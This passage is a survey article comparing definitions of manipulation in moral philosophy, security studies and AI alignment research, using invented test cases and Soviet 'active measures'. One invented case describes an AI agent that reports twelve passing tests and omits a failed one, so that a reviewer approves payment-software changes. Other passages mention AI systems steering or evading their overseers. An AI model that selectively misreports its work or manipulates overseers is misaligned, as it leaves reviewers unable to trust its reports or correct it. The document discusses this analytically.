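# What counts as manipulation: definitions in philosophy, security studies and AI alignment research

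## Influence, persuasion, coercion and the three uses of "manipulation"

Manipulation is, roughly, getting people to think, feel or act as one wants without giving them good reasons and without forcing them. Three fields use this everyday word as a technical term, each with a different meaning. Many moral philosophers use it for influence that bypasses or misdirects a person's reason. Security analysts use it for covert influence by a hostile state or group. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, use it for cases where an AI system steers the people who supervise it.

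The same act can therefore count as manipulation in one field but not in another. For example, a teenager might nag a parent for a new phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging among ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation, along with guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting. An analyst who tracks foreign propaganda would have no reason to record the teenager's nagging. An alignment researcher would have no reason to either, unless the nagging came from an AI system and wore down the engineer who decides whether to switch that system off.

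Researchers within each field also disagree about what counts as manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, report the worry that the word covers several phenomena with too little in common for a single analysis. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no consensus definition of manipulation by AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, acknowledges that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. Under a single heading, it uses the word in all three senses within a few paragraphs, discussing ethicists' concern that manipulated people do not control their own behaviour, then criminals and political actors who use AI to manipulate, then AI systems that evade oversight.

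### The basic terms

Influence is any effect that one party has on what another believes, wants, feels or does. A colleague who comes in whistling and cheers up the office has influenced everyone in it, perhaps without meaning to. The person, public, institution or system being influenced is the target. "Influence" is a convenient neutral umbrella term, but some writers use other words. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour, which makes manipulation one kind of persuasion. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss has used "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influence.

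Rational persuasion works by offering reasons and evidence that the target can weigh. For example, someone who wants to catch the earlier train might persuade a friend rationally by showing them on the timetable that the later one misses the connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the arguments must be honest and that the target must authentically endorse the new belief.

The boundary is hard to draw in practice, because anyone who gives reasons has to present them in some way. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. The figures are equivalent, and a surgeon who gives both must still put one first. Some defenders of "nudges", small deliberate changes to how a choice is presented, infer that because some frame is unavoidable, choosing one on purpose cannot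 be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this inference with an analogy. Passengers in a packed subway car can't avoid jostling one another, but that doesn't excuse a passenger on the way to a job interview who deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

Coercion leaves the target no acceptable alternative, usually through a threat. The standard example is a robber who says "your money or your life". Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes this kind, in which the victim acts to avoid a harm, from physical coercion, in which force moves or confines the victim's body. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves them unchanged and perverts the way the person chooses among them.

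Even so, threats can be hard to identify, because a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off, and "worse off" needs a baseline. Kiener recounts Robert Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. Some philosophers conclude that defining coercion requires saying what people owe each other. Others disagree, and point out that a police officer's legitimate "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as the robber's demand does.

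Deception, on the traditional definition, means intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver believes is false. It can be done without words. For example, a householder who wants to catch a thief might pack a bag to look as though he is leaving on holiday. He deceives the thief only if the thief believes he is leaving; otherwise he has only tried to deceive.

Scholars disagree about how deception relates to manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* treats deception as a special case of manipulation. The political theorist Robert Goodin took a position close to the reverse in 1980, arguing that manipulation is inherently deceptive. On his view, a tactic that creates no false impression cannot be manipulative, which would exclude much nagging.

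### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary talk because calling someone manipulative is normally a criticism.

How broadly manipulation is defined affects whether it can always be wrong. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, then dressing well for a job interview is manipulation. It coerces no one, and it isn't rational persuasion, because one good suit is little evidence of what a person is like from day to day. If manipulation is also always wrong, then dressing well for the interview is wrong. Few people would accept that, so either the definition or the claim that manipulation is always wrong must be rejected.

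The philosopher Allen Wood argues against defining manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way one might define murder as wrongful homicide. He says moral argument should proceed from facts about a situation that give people reasons to condemn it, and a word that already implies condemnation cannot supply such a fact. Jongepier and Klenk illustrate the point with social media. If someone asks what is morally troubling about it, the answer that it can be manipulative explains much less if "manipulative" already means "bad". They also repeat Wood's example of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security, and many people would applaud the politician for this.

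On the second question, philosophers often test their views on extreme cases, such as an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Few philosophers think this is wrong whatever the consequences. Some hold that manipulation always counts against an act but that other considerations can outweigh it, so the interrogator should still prefer a non-manipulative method if one is available. Others hold that manipulation is only presumed wrong and that the presumption does not apply in a case like this, so the interrogator has no moral reason to look for another method. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She argues that the presumption sometimes does not apply, as with misdirection in a game, and that other considerations may outweigh it when it does.

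Harm and loss of autonomy are natural explanations of why manipulation is wrong, but neither covers every case. Manipulating someone for their own good may do no harm and still seem objectionable. Loss of autonomy doesn't easily explain the case of a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision seems to support her autonomy, at least in the longer run, but it would still have been better to find another way.

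### Three formulas and five questions

Moral philosophers usually define manipulation as influence that bypasses or misdirects the target's reason, although rival accounts describe it as trickery or as pressure.

In security studies, manipulation is covert, coordinated influence by an adversary. The European Union's diplomatic service tracks it as "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI), a pattern of intentional, coordinated behaviour that harms, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes (EEAS, 2026).

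In alignment research, manipulation means an AI system steering its overseers, the people or bodies with authority to evaluate, correct, retrain or shut it down. Researchers mostly use the term to describe what a "corrigible" system, one that lets its overseers correct it, would not do. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires that such a system not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without "inappropriately influencing" the overseer.

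The EEAS definition and Carey and Everitt's phrase both include part of an answer to the question of wrongness, the first by referring to harm and the second by using the word "inappropriately". Most philosophers try to keep that answer out of the definition. Some of the disagreement between the fields may come from this difference in method, not from different views of the facts.

Five questions make the definitions comparable:

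1. Who acts? It may be a private person, a threat actor (the state, group or person that analysts hold responsible for a hostile operation) or an AI system. Carroll and colleagues separate AI systems that manipulate without any human intending it from people who use AI to manipulate others, as in a disinformation campaign. The same machine-written paragraph could come from either.
2. On whom? The target may be a friend, an electorate or the engineer with the off switch.
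3. By what means? Pressure, false identities, a flood of messages and a careful choice of facts are all candidates.
4. What does the influencer hide? It could be the source of the influence, the method or the aim, and hiding one is compatible with being open about the others. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), manipulation is "often" covert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the target's lack of full awareness or understanding part of the definition.
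5. With what intention? The influencer may intend to mislead, may intend only to get a result by whatever works, or may have no intention at all.

The last two questions correspond to covertness and intent, two of the four dimensions along which Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation by AI. The other two are incentives and harm. A system has an incentive to influence a person when changing that person's beliefs or behaviour would improve its score in training. This bears on the fifth question, because an incentive can exist even if nobody can show that the system intends anything. Harm belongs with the question of wrongness. Carroll and colleagues note that making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely because people do not bother to change a default. One might call that manipulation and still think it beneficial.

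### Three test cases

The following cases are invented. They are plain enough to put to any of the definitions.

Case A is an open guilt trip. A man is moving house on Saturday and wants a friend's help, but she tells him she would rather visit her sister. He reminds her that he drove her to hospital every week last winter and says he will be hurt if she does not come. Both statements are true, and he is open about what he wants and why he is mentioning the hospital trips. She recognises the tactic, feels guilty anyway, and cancels the visit.

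Case B is a news site that covers one country's politics in that country's language and looks like a small independent outlet. A foreign government pays for it and directs its editors through a front company, and the site publishes nothing about its ownership. Every story is accurate, but the editors pick only stories that make the country's alliances look costly and its leaders incompetent, and they drop accurate stories that point the other way. Similar sites exist. EEAS, which detected 540 incidents in 2025, reports that state actors and their proxies create inauthentic "news" outlets almost continuously and conceal where the outlets come from.

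Case C is a report to a human reviewer by an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent has rewritten part of a company's payment software, and the reviewer can approve the change, send it back or take the agent off the job. The agent ran thirteen tests, and one failed. In its report, it describes the twelve that passed accurately and in some detail. It doesn't mention the failed test, but it doesn't claim that all the tests passed either. The reviewer approves the change. The agent's reason for leaving out the failure is unspecified for now.

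None of the three cases has a false statement in its content. Cases that included a lie would reveal little, since nearly everyone objects to lying. A definition that condemns or clears these three has to do so on other grounds.

A speaker can still deceive someone by saying something true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* describes the "palter", a true statement made to imply something false. For example, an academic palters by booking a restaurant table as "Dr." in the hope that the staff will expect a wealthy physician.

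Whether silence counts as deception is more contentious. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted letting someone go on without a true belief as deception. Critics reply that ignorance differs from error, as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from being sure that it is Riga. The answer in case C may depend largely on whether the reviewer simply does not know about the thirteenth test or has come to believe that nothing failed.

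## Philosophical definitions: bypassed reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. They disagree about whether bypassed reason, trickery or pressure defines it. A few combine these ideas, and a minority doubts that any definition can succeed.

Bypassing is the best known of these ideas, but philosophers have never agreed on it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, described "bypass or subvert" as the dominant view, if there was one, and Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, thinks it is still the most popular. Both reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats bypassing as one of several families of accounts. It adds that people who say manipulation bypasses reason don't always make clear whether they are defining manipulation or only describing it.

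### Bypassing reason

On a strict reading, bypassing someone's reason means changing what they do without engaging their deliberation. For example, an advertiser might flash the words "Drink Coke" on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and viewers might then buy Coke without thinking about it. Hypnosis and behavioural conditioning are other common examples. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, these techniques almost certainly work much less well than people imagine, but if they did work that way, they would clearly be manipulation. The philosopher Eric Cave adds appeals to unconscious motives, although he doesn't claim that all manipulation bypasses reason in this way.

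Very little of what people ordinarily call manipulation fits the strict reading. A parent whose child nags for a phone still deliberates, perhaps by weighing the price of the phone against another week of nagging. In case A, the open guilt trip, the woman recognises the tactic, thinks about the hospital trips and her sister, and decides. On the strict reading, her friend has not bypassed her reason and so has not manipulated her.

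Even some deceptive tactics depend on the target's reasoning. Gorin imagines a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God's existence but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The tactic works only if these voters infer that he is like them and that this gives them a reason to vote for him.

A looser definition is that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that it escapes the target's conscious attention. Another is that manipulation puts something non-rational into the target's deliberation. Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation perverts the way a person chooses suggests this second definition. Case A would count as manipulation under that definition if feeling guilty is a non-rational influence.

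This looser reading also counts many seemingly innocent influences as manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body affect smokers who already know the facts, but few people think the pictures manipulate them. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine being on the receiving end, which often works through feeling more than argument. Dressing well for an interview would count too. Cohen argues that the problem extends to language itself. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a sneer, depending on the speaker's tone. Tone isn't a reason that the listener can assess, so if every non-rational influence were manipulation, nearly all speech would be manipulative.

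In the encyclopedia entry *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) considers a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes it will make his date feel attracted to him, and he doesn't expect her to reflect on it first. Todd suggests two explanations for why this seems harmless: the man isn't using special knowledge of her psychology, and people who go on dates know that others will try to look and smell attractive. If either explanation is right, whether influence is manipulative depends on how closely someone has tailored it to the target, or on whether the target could have expected it, neither of which has much to do with bypassing reason.

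A defender could instead widen "reason" to include fitting emotions. Fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, so a picture that frightens a smoker may help her appreciate a reason she already has. That deals with the smoking warnings, but some appeals to emotion are manipulative, and the definition now has to distinguish them from the rest, which is close to the question it was meant to answer. In case A, saying that reason includes emotion doesn't settle whether the woman's guilt is excessive or an appropriate way of noticing that she owes her friend something.

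### Manipulating people with good reasons

Many philosophers say that manipulation bypasses *or subverts* reason, an account that goes back at least to Lawrence Stern in 1974. Subverting someone's reason means engaging it but making it work badly. The account therefore covers the candidate who quotes Scripture, since his voters reason from false beliefs about him. Gorin argues that it still fails, because a manipulator can give people good reasons and leave their ability to reason intact.

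He tries out wider and wider meanings of "subvert". One is putting people into a state in which they can't think properly, as officials do when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill. This leaves out a doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment and tells her how many patients die instead of how many survive, knowing that this framing will put her off. The patient is calm, and the doctor has used a bias she already had without disturbing her thinking.

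Perhaps, then, subverting someone's reason means preventing it from serving its function, which is to help them achieve their own ends. The doctor does this, because his patient wants any treatment that might help her. Gorin replies with the case of Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced he would have no reason to live without God. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the most powerful arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. James used only arguments, and Jacques reasoned correctly from his own beliefs and values.

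One could object that Jacques's reason did fail, because losing his belief in God was not really a good reason to die. On this wider view, the job of reason is to guide people towards what they actually have reason to do, whatever they believe. Gorin answers with two more examples. In one, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months and prepares by giving her only sound arguments and sensible advice, so that she will trust him. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the other, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows that she can't win on it. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and begins aggressively cutting emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones. The friend and the voters acted on good reasons, but the man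 and the candidate still seem to have manipulated them.

Gorin's explanation starts from the philosopher Claudia Mills's observation that manipulators treat reasons as levers, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that someone who cares only about what works will also use good reasons whenever they work best.

The argument depends on accepting Gorin's verdicts about the examples, and each example leaves a defender of "bypass or subvert" some room to reply. The first verdict is hard to reject, since most people would feel manipulated if they later found the plan in a friend's diary. But the friend in the example mistakenly thought her adviser was being straightforward with her, and the voters were wrong about what the candidate mainly wanted to do in office. If those errors explain the verdicts, the examples show that good arguments can be part of a deception,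 which is less surprising than the claim that good arguments can manipulate by themselves. The case of Jacques doesn't depend on an error about James, but the defender can still deny that Jacques had a good reason to die.

Gorin's own definition shifts attention from the target's thinking to the way the influencer treats reasons. As Cohen sets it out, A manipulates B into doing something if and only if A deliberately influences B to do it, without coercion, and one of the following holds:

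1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but this isn't what motivates A.
3. B's sufficient reason does motivate A, but A deliberately gets B to act on some other reason.
4. A uses a means of influence that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as background music or a framing effect.

Case A probably meets condition 2. The man may well believe that gratitude gives his friend sufficient reason to help, but his motive is that he needs someone to carry boxes. The difficulty is that the same is true of almost anyone who asks for a favour and gives a good reason for it. Cohen adds that if people always act out of self-interest, as many thinkers have believed, nearly all good advice would count as manipulation.

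Cohen also describes two conversations that the definition doesn't distinguish. David hopes to meet a friend of Dina's at a party, and the friend will come only if Dina does. In one version, Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully says that she would meet people useful for her career. In the other, he approaches her and says the same thing, knowing that she is attracted to him. Cohen thinks only the second is manipulation. But David's reasons and ulterior motive are the same in both, and none of Gorin's four conditions concerns who started the conversation, so anyone applying the definition must already be able to recognise manipulation.

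Other philosophers focus on the target. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some types of it, intentionally uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. A graphic warning that finally makes a smoker feel some fear of lung cancer would not count, since the smoker arguably deliberates better than before. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators exploit a person's capacity to act on reasons rather than bypass her reason. On his account, they turn this capacity against her, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason.

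These accounts hold that manipulation works against reason, without making the implausible claim that it stops people from reasoning. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that they don't specify which of the many notions of reason they mean, such as moral, prudential, subjective or objective. In Case A, gratitude gives the woman a moral reason to help with the move. If she would have a much better day with her sister, she has a prudential reason to go there instead. If her sister is ill and hasn't told anyone, the woman also has an objective reason to visit that she doesn't know about. Whether the guilt trip made her respond worse to her reasons depends on which of these reasons count.

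### Trickery

Trickery accounts liken manipulation to deception. Robert Goodin's narrow version holds that manipulation is always deceptive. Later versions allow that a manipulator can trick someone into other faulty states besides false beliefs. Mills wrote that the manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". Robert Noggle's more general account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that to act manipulatively is to try to make someone's mental states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand.

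Shakespeare's Iago fits this account very well. He gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unjustified jealousy. Gaslighting also fits, since it tricks people into wrongly distrusting their own judgement. Anne Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the target must fall short in a way that is typically, or probably in the present case, against the target's interests.

Noggle also distinguishes manipulation from innocent non-rational influence by whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the target's position as a decision-maker. A health official who shows smokers a frightening picture to make their fear match the danger isn't manipulating them, but an official who used the same picture to frighten people about something harmless would be.

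Supporters of the trickery view disagree about whose standards decide whether a mental state is faulty. For Mills and for Noggle in 1996, the influencer's own standards matter. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits Noggle's definition with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy and practical rationality. The definition also keeps manipulation parallel to deception, which depends on what the deceiver believes. Hanna and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that the state must actually be faulty. Suppose a sincere believer in astrology frightens a friend out of taking a safe flight. The friend's fear is unfounded, but the astrologer thinks it is sensible, so only the second standard could make this manipulation. Or suppose a salesman talks a customer into buying shares he believes are worthless, and they turn out to be an excellent investment. By his own standards he has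 given her a false belief, although the belief is true. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on the question.

The two standards can lead to different conclusions in case A. Judged by his own standards, the man is manipulating his friend if he thinks she has every right to visit her sister and makes her feel guilty anyway, but not if he thinks she really ought to feel guilty about refusing. By the other standard, his opinion doesn't matter, and the answer depends on how much she actually owes him for a winter of hospital trips. On Barnhill's version, it also depends on whether giving up the visit was bad for her.

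Gorin objects that Noggle's 1996 account does not cover people who manipulate others into doing what the manipulator sincerely thinks best. This objection seems weaker than his argument against "bypass or subvert", because if a friend exaggerates a danger to get someone to do the right thing, the fear is still faulty even though the action is right.

Cohen's counterexamples are harder to answer because the target doesn't end up in an obviously faulty mental state. In one, a beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, then approaches the father in front of his children. The father often gives to charity, wants to set his children a good example, and can see the contrast between the chocolates and the beggar's need. He gives money, in keeping with his values. The beggar planned all of this, and Cohen thinks he has clearly manipulated the father. A critic could say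 that the beggar was only shrewd about when to ask. Unless one shares Cohen's judgement, the example doesn't show that manipulation can occur without trickery.

Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are harder cases for the trickery account, because more people agree that they are manipulation. They do not seem to involve trickery, and it isn't clear that they create any faulty mental state. For example, a teenager who keeps asking for a phone has not misled anyone about how much he wants it.

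Philosophers also dispute whether every deception is manipulation. Todd adapts an example from Joel Rudinow in which a man at a fork in the road sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk, because he gets a dollar for every car that arrives there. The travellers might feel duped when they find out, but they probably wouldn't say he had manipulated them. Todd suspects that the trick is not sophisticated enough, since it relies only on people's general tendency to trust directions. Cohen makes a similar point about a grumpy man who, just to avoid a conversation, falsely tells a stranger that he doesn't know the way to the market. The man takes no interest in how the stranger thinks and has no plan for him. If this is right, trickery is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

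### Pressure

Nagging and emotional blackmail are central cases for philosophers who think of manipulation as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early account of this view in their 1986 book on informed consent. They describe a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her, so he agrees. He could have refused, although it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King count cases like this, which lie between persuasion and force, as manipulation.

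This suggests a scale, with rational persuasion exerting no pressure, coercion exerting the most, and manipulation in between. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver draw the line between manipulation and coercion at incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most of these writers are more fairly read as claiming that non-coercive pressure is enough to make an influence manipulative, not that all manipulation is pressure.

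Case A is manipulation on this account. The man makes refusing unpleasant for his friend, because she will feel guilty and he will be hurt, but she could still refuse. It doesn't matter that everything he says is true, or that she recognises the tactic. Her position is much like that of the patient who wants to please his doctor.

However, the kind of pressure seems to matter, not just the amount. If the man had offered her £300 to help, she might have found that harder to turn down than the guilt trip, but an ordinary offer of payment isn't manipulation. Cohen compares a gang member who demands someone's shoes under threat of a beating with a rich man who, to amuse himself, offers a million dollars for them. The money might be harder to resist, but people would normally call the threat coercive and the teasing offer manipulative.

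Whether a statement is manipulative can also depend on context. Cohen gives the example of someone telling their partner, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on the relationship and on how the partner takes it, this could be an honest reminder of what is at stake, manipulative pressure or an outright threat. Some manipulation involves no pressure. A person who knows that people tend to pick the first option they hear can influence a choice by mentioning one option first.

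### Can one definition cover both?

If trickery accounts miss nagging and pressure accounts miss misdirection, an obvious solution is to count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978. He first defined attempting to manipulate someone as trying to influence their behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure counts only when the manipulator directs it at a weakness that he thinks will make the target unable to resist, so his final version mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness. On that version, whether the man in case A tried to manipulate his friend depends on why he mentioned the hospital trips. He was playing on a weakness if he chose them because he knows that his friend can't bear to seem ungrateful, but this is less clear if he would have said the same to anyone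 he had once helped.

Definitions that count either trickery or pressure as manipulation cover more cases, but they don't explain why both are manipulation. Patricia Greenspan suggested that manipulation is a hybrid with elements of both coercion and deception. Many real cases have both, as when a teenager pressures a friend to smoke by exaggerating how much everyone will despise them for refusing. But other cases seem to have only one, such as peer pressure that involves no false beliefs and misdirection that involves no pressure.

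*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) recounts another of Rudinow's examples, which raises a different problem. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb a water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to let him in. He does, and the police talk him down, bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight. Smith changed what the police believed. He did not trick the officer, whom he had told in advance, but he left the officer little choice.

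Noggle calls the first psychological manipulation and the second situational manipulation. Politics has many examples of the second kind. Opponents of a bill may attach an amendment so unpopular that the bill's supporters vote the whole bill down. A party that redraws electoral districts in its own favour may not need to change anyone's mind. Accounts that define manipulation in terms of faulty reasoning don't easily cover these tactics, since people may respond sensibly to the situation the manipulator has put them in.

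Mills prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for influence that changes something internal to the target, but that line is hard to draw. When the man in case A says that he will be hurt, he takes away his friend's option of visiting her sister without upsetting him. This changes her situation, so Mills might not count it as manipulation, but it also works directly on her feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the same difficulty about emotional blackmail in general.

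Noggle has tried to show that trickery and pressure are alike, first in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and then in a book, *Manipulation* (2025). In the book, he defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. In pressure, it is weakness of will ("akrasia"), or acting against one's own judgement of what is best. For example, a teenager might think that smoking a cigarette is worse than putting up with his friends' teasing, but smoke it anyway because the teasing is happening now.

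This lets Noggle separate manipulative pressure from ordinary incentives. Someone who accepts fair payment for a day's work makes no mistake, because the money makes working the better option. Nor does someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint, since that is the least bad option. On Noggle's account, pressure is manipulative when the target gives in even though the pressure isn't enough to make giving in the best choice.

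Whether case A is manipulation then depends on what the woman was thinking when she cancelled her visit. If she believed she should go to her sister's but couldn't face the guilt, that was weakness of will, and her friend's pressure worked through a mistake. But she may have decided that helping him was the best thing to do because he would be so hurt. In that case she made no mistake, so he did not manipulate her in this sense, even though he said the same words.

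Cohen thinks this second kind of case shows that the account is wrong. In one example, a couple are discussing whether to take the family camping. The partner who wants to go calls out to the children, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The other partner correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Cohen considers this a clear case of manipulation by pressure, yet the reluctant partner makes no mistake. A defender of Noggle could reply that calling out to the children was situational manipulation, and Cohen says that one can treat it that way. But then the mistake account would not cover all manipulation and would lose some of its appeal as a unified theory.

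In another of Cohen's examples, a man can't bring himself to make a final decision, although everyone can see that he will choose the better of two options. A friend fears he will miss his chance and harasses him until he shouts that he will take the better option. The friend used pressure, but the choice was right by the man's own standards. This example is harder for Noggle to set aside, because the friend works directly on the man's state of mind. It seems that weakness of will explains some manipulative pressure, but that nobody has yet shown that it explains all of it.

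Marcia Baron suggested looking for what manipulators, rather than their methods, have in common. In a 2003 paper she described manipulativeness as a vice of excess, a tendency to go too far in trying to influence other people. The opposite vice is doing too little, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. This account covers both trickery and pressure, but it is too broad, because it also covers robbers and people who keep offering rational arguments after someone has asked them to stop. Baron and Michael Klenk have since examined recklessness and indifference more closely, which bear on whether manipulation requires intent.

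### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers conclude from these failures that manipulation has no definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word is connected to many features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and interference with rational deliberation, but that no single feature is necessary or sufficient. Todd describes a similar view, in which cases of manipulation bear a family resemblance to one another but don't all share any one trait.

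Shlomo Cohen has developed this idea furthest. His 2025 book came out within months of Noggle's. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies announced a debate between Cohen and Noggle in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, scheduled for September 2026, with commentaries by four other authors to follow in March 2027.

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that people recognise manipulation by perceiving it through a metaphor, "mechanification", in which they see one person's influence on another as the operation of a machine. The everyday phrases "pushing her buttons" and "pulling his strings" express the same idea. In a later chapter, *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) lists ten criteria that help to determine whether an influence looks this way. Two concern the kind and intensity of the influencer's intention. The others are getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological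 vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, lack of transparency, the effect on the target, whether the influencer acts for his own sake, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and how little one would expect such influence in the situation. None of the criteria is necessary, but the more of them an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

Case A has some of these features. The man acts for his own sake, knows how his friend will feel, and makes use of her conscience. But he is completely open about it and has no larger plan for her, and friends do sometimes remind each other of old favours. This would probably make case A a mild or borderline example, which seems reasonable and may explain why people disagree about guilt trips. But the criteria have no set weights, so two people could apply them carefully and still reach different conclusions.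 Cohen accepts that there is no clear boundary.

Other writers think that much useful work on manipulation can go ahead without a definition, though they don't necessarily claim that one is impossible. Barnhill argued in 2022 that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that made someone complain, and then asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. In case A, one would ask whether it is fair to call in a favour by making a friend feel guilty. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept. But he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition is good enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate. Sophie Gibert argues that philosophers can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining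 it.

Gibert's position is connected to her view of why manipulation is wrong, a question philosophers dispute. Many think it is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Sarah Buss replies that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since even courtship often involves some. Defenders of the autonomy view can answer that false beliefs and pressure still make it harder for people to achieve their chosen ends. Others appeal to Kant's idea that it is wrong to treat people as mere things. Mills says that manipulators use reasons as levers, and Renzo says that they use a person's own agency to serve the manipulator's ends. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, thinks that the essence of manipulation is treating others as if they were machines, but denies that it is necessarily disrespectful.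 *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds the welfare argument that manipulators replace people's choices with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less about those people's lives. Noggle's explanation is that manipulation causes mistakes and mistakes are bad, although this may not account for why being manipulated often feels like a violation. Gibert rejects the search for any special wrong. On her "Reductive View", wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right. To defend this, she would have to find such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and each of those rights would need independent support.

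## Security definitions: covert influence by an adversary

Security analysts try to recognise an adversary's influence operations and help governments and platforms respond to them. Their definitions therefore describe who is acting and how, in terms an investigator can check. Few mention what happens in the target's mind, which is the main focus of most philosophical definitions.

### Active measures

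The KGB, the Soviet Union's intelligence and security service, called its attempts to influence other countries "active measures". *On KGB Usage of ‘Active Measures’* (2018) gives the service's own definition from the 1970s, which covers operations aimed at "exerting useful influence" on a target country's politics and foreign policy, misleading the adversary, weakening his position, disrupting his hostile plans and achieving "other aims". The definition excludes very little because it includes "other aims". Misleading the adversary is only one of the aims listed, so an operation could be an active measure without deceiving anyone.

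The KGB planned active measures methodically. In April 1974 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, wrote under a pseudonym to KGB stations in Beirut, Cairo, Damascus and other cities. According to the summary in the Wilson Center's *A Directive from the Centre* (2007), he told them to prepare these measures in advance for future contingencies.

Juurvee (2018), in *The resurrection of 'active measures'*, describes how KGB officers mailed documents, some authentic and some forged, to newspapers and politicians. They also recruited "agents of influence", people who used a public position to sway policy or opinion on the KGB's instructions, usually for money. But Juurvee thinks the KGB's main strength was its "confidential contacts", foreigners who did favours for Soviet officers out of conviction, friendship or self-interest, without any obligation. Some believed the officers were ordinary diplomats.

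Western writers disagreed about whether active measures had to be deceptive. Richard Shultz and Roy Godson published a definition in 1984 that Godson (2017) repeated in *Disinformation*, his testimony to a US Senate committee. It covers overt and covert techniques for influencing events and behaviour in foreign countries, which "frequently" involve attempts to deceive. The US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) defined active measures more narrowly. It distinguished active measures, which are deceptive and include front groups and disinformation, from propaganda, which is information that reflects a government's perspective. If a Soviet embassy published a pamphlet under its own name, Shultz and Godson could call this an active measure, but the State Department would call it propaganda.

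### Reflexive control

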